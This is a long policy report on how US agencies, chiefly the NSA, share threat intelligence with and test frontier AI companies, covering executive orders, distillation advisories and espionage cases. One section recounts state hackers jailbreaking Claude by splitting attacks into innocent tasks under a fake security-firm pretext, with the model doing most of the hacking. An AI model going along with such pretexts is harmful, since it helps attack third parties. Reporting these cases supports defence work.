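The NSA belongs to the department that issued the designation, yet it had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview that April, and Anthropic engineers have worked at the agency. So liaison can survive a serious dispute, at least when the agency badly wants what the company has. A smaller company with nothing the NSA needs would be in a much weaker position.

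In June a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline for about 18 days. Even if such an order is justified, it gives AI companies a reason to be careful about what they tell the government. A company that reports that its model has become good at hacking helps officials prepare, but it may also give them grounds to restrict the model. The 2015 Act might not protect the company, because a test of a model's abilities probably doesn't count as an "indicator" under the Act.

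### The objection from civil liberties

The FBI generally needs a warrant to read someone's emails. That constitutional rule applies to the government, so a company that finds the same emails while examining an attack doesn't need a warrant. Privacy laws restrict what the company can pass on, but the 2015 Act overrides them for sharing that meets its conditions. Senator Ron Wyden called the bill "a surveillance bill by another name", and critics worried in 2015 that companies could voluntarily give agencies information that would otherwise require a judge's approval.

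Congress put several safeguards in the Act. Companies and agencies have to remove unrelated personal information. Agencies can use what they receive for cybersecurity and a limited set of other purposes, such as preventing deaths and prosecuting identity theft or espionage. Companies are supposed to send material to a civilian department, and inspectors general check whether agencies follow the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, their recent reviews haven't found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act.

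That is reassuring but doesn't fully answer the critics. The rules allow companies to share personal information related to a threat, such as a hacked employee's email, and Homeland Security's system passes indicators to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A company can protect people better by sharing only the server address and the time of the connection, which is often all that other companies need.

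Senator Paul worries that officials can use friendly contacts to pressure companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to officials' dealings with social media platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it didn't decide whether the officials had gone too far. Paul's amendment would restrict such pressure, but if its wording is vague, it could also make an FBI agent hesitate before calling a platform about a foreign hacker.

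The hardest conflict involves Section 702, the surveillance law behind Prism. It lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and agencies can later search the results for information about Americans. The law expired in June 2026, but court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House has passed a renewal that would require FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' information, but reform groups want a warrant requirement.

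The FBI uses some of those searches to find victims to warn. In 2021 it ran as many as 3.4 million searches using Americans' details, and more than half were connected to foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. An agent searching intercepted messages for a utility's name usually has no evidence that the utility has committed a crime, so a judge might have no grounds to issue a warrant. Reformers have proposed exceptions to a warrant requirement for emergencies, for searches using the technical traces of malware, and for people who consent. The consent exception could work well for companies with a liaison agreement, which could consent in advance, but it wouldn't help a utility like Littleton's, which had no such agreement.

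## What was the NSA's AI Security Center set up to do?

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* says the announcement followed an NSA study that found securing AI models against theft and sabotage was a major national security challenge. A foreign state that copies a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it. Nakasone said the United States had to stop foreign actors from stealing its AI capabilities, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*.

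Nakasone described the centre's work more narrowly. It would use foreign intelligence to help develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. It would also promote the secure adoption of AI in the defense industrial base and in national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence operations. These are mostly users of AI. In the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, he mentions AI developers only as part of "U.S. Industry", which the centre would work with alongside national labs, academics and some foreign partners.

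The NSA put the new unit inside its Collaboration Center, which already had industry partners. A year later General Timothy Haugh, by then the NSA's director, said the unit could be most useful in protecting intellectual property and defending models against misuse. Kristina Walter, who then ran the Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with key AI companies, but the NSA's page for the centre does not name them.

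By November 2026 that page listed the unit as the Super Intelligence Security Center, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 29 September he ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The NSA hasn't explained when or why it renamed the centre, and nothing suggests that the centre's work changed too.

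### What if an AI company has no defence contract?

The NSA now describes the centre's goal as defending "the Nation's AI", which is much broader than the two areas Nakasone named. But the Collaboration Center offers its free services only to companies with defence work or access to the Pentagon's non-public information.

Several of the largest developers probably qualified. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's eligibility became less certain after its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. A start-up that sells only to businesses would not qualify, even if Chinese hackers were trying to copy its model.

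A company without a contract can still become a partner, as many security firms have, but the agency chooses whom to work with. This is probably the more useful arrangement for a frontier AI company. Google, for example, doesn't need a free service to block malicious domains, but it might need to know that a foreign intelligence service has approached one of its engineers, which it can't learn by scanning its own network.

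### Guidance on AI security

The centre's first publication was *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which it released in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The advice is mainly for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. It recommends that they keep the weights in an isolated part of the network, limit who can reach them, check that nobody has altered the model's files, and log inputs and outputs. A hospital that installs a model on its own servers could use this as a checklist, though the frontier developers presumably knew most of it already.

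In May 2025 the centre and several of the same agencies published guidance on protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI. One attack it covers targets training datasets that are only lists of web links. When a listed site's registration expires, an attacker can buy the address and put different material there, which developers will then collect when they download the dataset. The guidance recommends that whoever compiles the dataset attach a digital fingerprint to each item, so that developers can detect and discard anything that has changed.

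In December 2025 the NSA also joined CISA, Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing principles for using AI with the computers that control physical equipment. In June 2026 the NSA and its counterparts in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said in a joint statement that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk.

All of this is general guidance. It could make a theft harder, but a company can't learn from it that anyone is attempting one, so it fails the first test of an actionable warning. On 8 September 2026, however, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about particular attackers when they published an advisory accusing China-based AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

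### The offer in Memorandum 11

Two presidential documents gave the NSA new work with AI companies in June 2026. Trump signed one of them, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on 5 June. Section 4(c) directed four officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days (by 3 October) to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The four were the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the director of the NSA, acting through the AI Security Center.

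The White House text doesn't require a company to have a defence contract, so it removes the main obstacle for a developer that sells only to civilians. It lists six forms of help that a partnership "may include", so all six are optional, and the officials could meet the deadline with a partnership that never produced a warning.

Sharing threat intelligence comes closest to liaison. The memorandum sets no deadline for passing on a warning and doesn't change the rules for declassifying one.

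The second form is joint red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. NSA staff could imitate the methods of a particular foreign group while the company's staff tried to detect them. The company would learn where its defences were weak, whether or not that group was targeting it.

Help with personnel vetting could be especially valuable, because an employee with legitimate access may be able to copy weights without breaking in. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but not intelligence files. The memorandum doesn't specify what the agencies would check, what they would tell the employer, or how an applicant could challenge a mistake. Many AI researchers come from abroad, and one of them could lose a career over a secret suspicion that may be wrong.

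The fourth form is joint security research that companies "cannot undertake alone". The text gives no examples, but one could be hardware that keeps weights encrypted even if an attacker physically opens the machine. The fifth is better physical and cyber security for data centres. Both could take years to produce results, unlike a phone call about a hostile server.

The last is technical support "similar" to that given to defence contractors. This might open the Collaboration Center's free services to AI companies without contracts, although similar support need not be the same. A company that gets nothing can't sue, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

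The list of four officials leaves out the FBI director and the head of CISA, although their agencies make most of the known calls to victims. Under the memorandum, agencies should coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable," but it puts nobody in charge of this. An AI company with an NSA partnership could therefore still get its most important call from an FBI agent who doesn't know about the partnership.

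Section 4(c) also doesn't order anyone to collect more intelligence about attempts to steal American models. In another part of the memorandum, Trump told the DNI to make foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis. Agencies that watch Chinese AI developers more closely may discover a theft along the way, but that is a by-product. (The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which may be more direct.)

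### Executive Order 14409 and the secret benchmark

Trump had signed the other document, Executive Order 14409, which deals with what models can do to other people's computers, three days earlier. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting several other officials.

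The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are thus counted back from the first limited release, and the public launch may come later. The order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

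Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, although most of the scheme is voluntary. That is true in practice for a model already on sale, since the NSA can test it as any customer could. But to test an unreleased model, the NSA needs the company to provide access, which the order doesn't require.

The secrecy of the threshold is a bigger problem for developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the secrecy may let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. A company could find that a model it planned to release next month is now covered, and outsiders couldn't check whether the agencies had treated similar models alike. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a published test might show criminals which hacking tasks a model can do, and developers could train their models to get a particular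 score. Under the order, agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything.

### What existed after the deadline?

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers about the testing programme. He didn't name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He also didn't say whether the programme was fully running or whether any company had provided an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

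That month the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude models with publicly available weights. This is odd, because an early test would be more useful for a model that nobody can recall once people have downloaded it than for one that runs only on a company's own servers and can be withdrawn.

The administration finalised the framework in August but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He called the system "de facto" licensing, despite the order's disclaimer. He could be right if companies feel unable to refuse, but that is hard to judge without the terms.

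There is even less public evidence of the partnerships due by 3 October. No agency appears to have named a company that joined one, or announced how many exist. The partnerships may be secret, since a company might not want its foreign customers to know that it works with the NSA. The agencies may also have missed the deadline.

Companies seem to be giving the NSA information. On 2 December the agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems in use, as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the government's call to upgrade. The next day officials repeated their assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers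 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies warned the government, and through it everyone who relies on the encryption. This case doesn't show that the NSA has warned the companies about anything, or that the exchange came from a section 4(c) partnership.

The NSA was also reorganising when the deadline passed. It planned to start setting up new mission centres, including one for AI, in October and to have them fully working in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. The partisan site RedState, in *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring* (2026), repeated a press report that cybersecurity would have a separate organisation. If so, the AI Security Center could end up in either the AI mission centre or the cybersecurity organisation. Joining the AI mission centre might bring it closer to the agency's best AI specialists,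 but further from the Collaboration Center staff who know the companies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, the day after the partnership deadline, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August, leads it. Trump's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

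The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and many other groups. The June documents still apply, so the NSA's director decides which models are covered and answers to the Secretary of War, and the same four officials are responsible for the partnerships. But Clayton, who was already one of the four, now also has a direct line to the president on AI. If the NSA and the Energy Department both want to run security exercises at the same company, he is the obvious person to settle it, a job the memorandum hadn't assigned to anyone in particular.

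Clayton could also address late warnings. As DNI, he sets the rules on tearlines, the releasable portions of secret reports. He could require agencies to write one whenever a report mentions a threat to a frontier AI company, and to mark the request as urgent. He hasn't announced this change.

The Force's charter suggests more of a focus on reporting by companies. It calls for a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton said the Force had 120 days to produce a report, so it would be due around the start of February 2027.

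The choice of leaders could make companies less willing to talk. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies and take them to court, and the Pentagon buys their models. A company that describes a breach to the Force would want to know whether Ferguson's investigators will hear about it too. Trump's post mentions no rule that would keep the information separate.

### Can one agency be tester, user and protector?

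The NSA has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it tests AI models, uses them, and is now supposed to protect them. Kosiba's speech in August shows how easily testing and use get mixed, since he discussed both access to models for the testing programme and the agency's faster pace in acquiring the technology.

A model good enough at hacking to need a test is also one the NSA might want for its own hacking. During 30 days of early access, the agency could use the model to look for software flaws and try to keep some secret for spying. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use, but outsiders can't tell whether those limits prohibit this while the framework is unpublished.

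A company may also hesitate to admit a security failure to a customer. In Memorandum 11, Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to disable or change an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason. So a company that fell out with the Pentagon could keep some protection under its contracts, but only through a waiver that officials might not renew.

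OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models, according to Horizon. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Yet the June order gives its parent agency only a consulting role, and the memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department.

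The case for the NSA is that it knows much more about hacking. A tester has to judge whether a model would give a skilled foreign group something it doesn't already have, and much of what the government knows about those groups is secret. Horizon considers the agency's technical cyber staff among the strongest in government. Regular use of a model may also reveal weaknesses that a short test would miss. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is less sure that the agency can test models well. It points to what it calls a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025, and notes that the order doesn't explain how the testing will be staffed.

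Testing models and protecting them fit together fairly well, because the people who measure a model's abilities also learn which models a thief would most want. Most of the conflict comes from using the models, which gives the NSA a reason to be lenient with a supplier it needs, or to want a powerful model kept from others for longer.

CAISI could run the tests and borrow NSA specialists for the classified parts. The two already work together on evaluations, so this wouldn't require a new institution, though involving two agencies could slow down a test that has to finish within 30 days. A simpler first step would be to publish the rules on what the NSA may do with a model during testing. This would reveal nothing about the benchmark and would let a company's lawyers know what the company would be agreeing to.

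## What warnings have AI companies received?

The agencies' most detailed public warning to AI companies is the advisory on distillation that the NSA, the FBI and CISA released on 8 September 2026. In a distillation attack, a rival opens accounts with an AI company, asks its model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival doesn't have to break in or steal the weights. Every question arrives on the company's own servers, so the company can see the attack better than anyone, but it may not know who is behind the accounts.

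The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

### How to spot a distiller

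According to the agencies, the Chinese companies hide by spreading their requests across the developers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers. Some of the resellers, known as "transfer stations", let customers in China get around the block on their country. Many of the requests are designed to make a model write out its reasoning, because a student model can learn more from the steps than from the answer alone.

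SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists several warning signs, including accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and unusual numbers of queries. A personal subscription that handles a company's worth of questions is also suspicious. But a busy start-up could look similar, so an AI company that closed every such account would lose some honest customers.

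The agencies recommended three immediate steps. AI companies should monitor for these signs. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. They should also share intelligence with other model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, since a distiller can divide its questions among several suppliers and look harmless to each. The drawback of the second step is that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

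### What the companies already knew

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Bloomberg reported at the time that Microsoft's researchers had noticed people possibly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI accounts in autumn 2024, roughly when the agencies say the campaigns began.

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large distillation attacks, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic published its findings on 23 February, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* gives its figures. The same month, Google reported that one campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google blamed companies and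 researchers around the world for such attempts and didn't name the Chinese firms.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, had also described the methods. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treated the extraction of written-out reasoning as one of the most urgent problems. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

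| | Public by the end of April 2026 | The September advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | The same three, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI |
| Scale | 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts | Billions of tokens (fragments of text) through millions of requests to four families of models |
| Targets | What each of the three companies wanted from Claude | Which American models each of the six companies targeted |
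| Chinese government's role | Not established | Probably aware |
| Defences | Anthropic was detecting coordinated accounts, making outputs less useful for copying, and sharing indicators | The same three measures |

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore already knew most of this, possibly even the scale. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 500 tokens, they would total 8 billion tokens, enough by themselves to account for "billions of tokens through millions of requests".

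The three extra names were probably more useful, at least to a company that had seen the traffic but couldn't tell who was behind it, though the developers may have identified these firms privately. The judgement about the Chinese government is the most likely to depend on secret intelligence. It could support sanctions or a diplomatic complaint, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide which account to close.

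The companies may also have supplied much of the evidence. Requests and tokens are easiest to count in their logs, and Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities and other AI developers. If so, the process resembled the first Volt Typhoon advisory, in which companies found the activity and the agencies warned others.

The advisory can still be useful to cloud providers and resellers that had never looked for distillation, because it gives them a list of signs and a reason to check. But it came more than six months after Anthropic's report and nearly two years after the campaigns began, and nobody has published a count of the accounts that companies closed because of it.

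### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, a team that searches OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The device's contents were encrypted.

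OpenAI says it used its AI models to trace the device to an employee and then referred the matter to the FBI. The room had no security camera, so the company installed one. The FBI claims this camera recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, checking behind the television, according to the Associated Press report *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026). OpenAI staff later opened a bag he had left unattended and, according to the complaint, found his identification and a similar device.

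FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, the same day OpenAI fired him. The company had coordinated the timing with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. OpenAI had gradually restricted his access to its systems and offices before firing him. Littleton's utility faced a similar conflict when federal officials asked it to leave its hackers in place, but OpenAI could at least limit his access.

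Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. In November prosecutors alleged that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of conversations recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also said he seemed to have uploaded some recordings to a file-sharing service.

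Prosecutors have not charged the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters with espionage. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The following week, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. These statements don't quite contradict each other, since having the material doesn't prove he stole it, but they leave it unclear how serious the case is.

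Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan in October but approved a $1 million bond on 24 November. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

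According to OpenAI, the company warned the FBI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and FBI Director Kash Patel praised the investigators after the arrest, but neither claimed that an agency had warned OpenAI. The sweep team found the device quickly, but if prosecutors are right about the September recordings, someone had been recording meetings for weeks before the sweep.

An earlier warning from an agency would have depended on what the agency knew. According to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, prosecutors say they learned from Alfozan's phone that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project. That doesn't show that any agency knew of the contact before the device turned up. Even if one had, a job offer from a person's home country isn't evidence of a crime. An agency that warned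 employers about such offers would probably damage the careers of many innocent people.

### Anthropic reports a spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

The hackers divided their attacks into tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions in each attack. The hackers got into a few of their targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

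Anthropic's staff noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days they investigated how far it had spread, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities.

Anthropic could see the attacks because the hackers were using its product. An intelligence agency might spend years trying to learn as much about a hacking group's targets and methods. As more hackers use commercial models, AI companies may learn of some attacks before the agencies do, and the most useful liaison could be one that helps the companies reach victims quickly. An FBI agent could have used Anthropic's list of 30 organisations to start making calls.

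No public account describes what the agencies contributed to the case. They may already have known about the hackers or helped to reach the targets. Anthropic's success is about as hard to check as most of the NSA's. The company didn't name the victims or report how many of them found or removed an intruder after it notified them. Some outside researchers also complained that it had published no indicators for other companies to search for.

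### A warning about encryption

The NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026 also began with information from AI companies, which had disclosed discoveries about encryption to the government. The agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency didn't name the companies or the algorithms affected.

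Anthropic had already made one discovery public, announcing on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. These standards rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Independent cryptographers said the new attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for current systems but reduced its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice.

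Anthropic had shown the results to the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing them. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that it isn't clear the NSA was responding to this discovery. The NSA referred to more than one company, and it left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Learning of a weakness in a new kind of encryption would also be an odd reason to tell everyone to adopt it faster.

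In the guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several older methods that it doesn't approve for government use, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The private discoveries may concern those methods. But the NSA didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened them, and it may have used the occasion to repeat advice it wanted people to follow anyway.

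The secrecy caused some confusion. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts said there is no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move to the new algorithms quickly. The main reason for urgency is that spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they can break the encryption, and a later upgrade can't protect messages already copied.

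The advisory's warning to network operators is fairly specific. It identifies methods to remove and suggests stopgaps for systems that can't change yet, such as 3,072-bit keys for the widely used RSA algorithm. Operators should isolate and monitor equipment that they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It is too soon to know how many operators will follow any of this advice.

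This case shows that AI companies will bring serious findings to the government before the public hears of them. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies also assessed the immediate risk with the companies. That is closer to a two-way exchange than the distillation advisory was.

The NSA might be tempted to keep such a discovery secret for its own codebreaking, as it has done with some software flaws, though nothing suggests that it did so here. Anthropic made secrecy harder by involving outside cryptographers, because the agency then wasn't the only one that knew.

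### Anthropic engineers inside the NSA

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help the agency use the company's Mythos model and adapt it to particular tasks, according to TechSpot. This is the closest known arrangement between an AI company and an intelligence agency, but it has little to do with warnings. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment.

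It isn't known whether the engineers take part in live hacking operations. One person close to the arrangement told the Financial Times that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

These engineers work on site, as embedded liaison officers do, but they bring the company's expertise to the agency, much as a software supplier sends staff to help a large customer. Proposals to protect AI companies usually have government staff bring intelligence to the company instead.

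The engineers might still improve Anthropic's security indirectly by helping NSA analysts understand which of the company's systems a thief would want, so that the analysts recognise relevant intercepts. But an engineer who learned at the NSA of a threat to Anthropic couldn't immediately tell the company's security team. The agency would first have to approve the release of that information, as it would for an outsider.

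### Has an agency privately warned an AI company?

There is no publicly documented case of a US agency privately warning a frontier AI company that someone was attacking it or planning to.

In the April memo on distillation, the White House promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry China's AI developers. If officials did follow up with lists of accounts or resellers, those could have been much more useful than the public advisory, but no company appears to have said that it received such a list.

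Agencies may still have given warnings that neither side disclosed. The public knows about the FBI's call to Littleton mainly because the utility's manager chose to talk about it.

For distillation attacks, the lack of any publicly reported government warning is slightly stronger evidence that none was given. AI companies have been keen to publicise these attacks, partly because the attacks support their case for restrictions on Chinese rivals. A government tip that exposed one would have strengthened that case, and a company could have mentioned the tip without naming an intelligence source.

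An older case at Google followed the same pattern as the case of the device at OpenAI. Linwei Ding, an engineer, began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres in May 2022. Google discovered suspicious uploads in December 2023 and referred the matter to law enforcement. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. An early warning could have prevented much of the theft, but no public evidence suggests that any agency knew about it before Google did.

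In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported in 2024 that executives told staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been much better placed to check.

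## What would liaison inside AI companies copy?

Several think tanks want permanent channels through which US agencies would warn AI companies about spies and hackers. Their plans mostly borrow from arrangements built for defence contractors, infrastructure operators or counterterrorism, so the record of those arrangements gives some idea of how well the proposals would work.

### Extending existing channels

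*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier AI developers. The NSA would help developers detect and analyse threats, and companies could decline. The offer would also cover data centres that hold model weights, which is sensible because AI companies often run their models on someone else's machines. Memorandum 11 has since directed the NSA and others to form partnerships much like these.

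The memo's other main idea is to make ODNI, the intelligence director's office, the central office for information about AI risks. ODNI would collect classified intelligence and combine it with what the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, learns from companies and outside evaluators. It would reach companies by copying the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative and building channels at several levels of classification. ODNI is a slightly awkward choice, since it declared its own cyber threat centre redundant in 2025. But its director now also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so the office is better placed to coordinate than it was when the memo came out.

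Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wants agencies to start sharing intelligence on cyber threats now, without waiting for new laws. It considers American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese government and thinks the strongest protection for their weights could take years to develop. In the meantime, agencies could use CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative or treat the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, as a single point of contact. A more ambitious option is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, like those that banks, hospitals and other industries already have. CSET accepts that sharing some intelligence would reveal too much about its source, but agencies could still teach companies what they have learned from protecting their own secret facilities.

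The most detailed version comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare three systems of enforced security standards with a fourth option, in which companies regulate themselves with government help. They rate this option low on security because it would protect only companies that choose to take part, and only in some areas. Its main advantage is that it places little burden on the companies.

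Under this option, one agency would be the main contact for all AI developers. Mitch and colleagues think the NSA or CISA may suit the job better than CAISI where intelligence is involved. They illustrate the exchange with a phishing campaign, in which attackers send AI company staff deceptive emails:

1. An intelligence agency writes a releasable tearline and sends it to the lead agency.
2. The lead agency passes it to the companies' security teams, who search for the indicators.
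3. Every company reports back, even if it found nothing.
4. The lead agency removes the companies' names, combines the results and returns them to the intelligence agency.
5. Companies that found something receive more detail.

In many of the channels described earlier, an agency sends out indicators and never learns what happened. The third step would fix this. Negative results are useful too, because if only one company out of six finds the phishing emails, the attackers probably want something that company has, and the agency can concentrate its help there.

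Mitch and colleagues also want the government to review how it ranks threats to AI companies among its priorities for collecting intelligence. This may be their most valuable recommendation, because a liaison officer can only pass on what an agency has collected. (Rosen and Covino want more collection too, but mainly on foreign countries' AI chips, models and talent.)

### A centre for classified threats

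In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that existing bodies can't do the most sensitive work because they lack the classified computers and legal authorities it requires and have too few people with high-level clearances. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and companies would exchange classified information. Hersman, now a researcher at GovAI, once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

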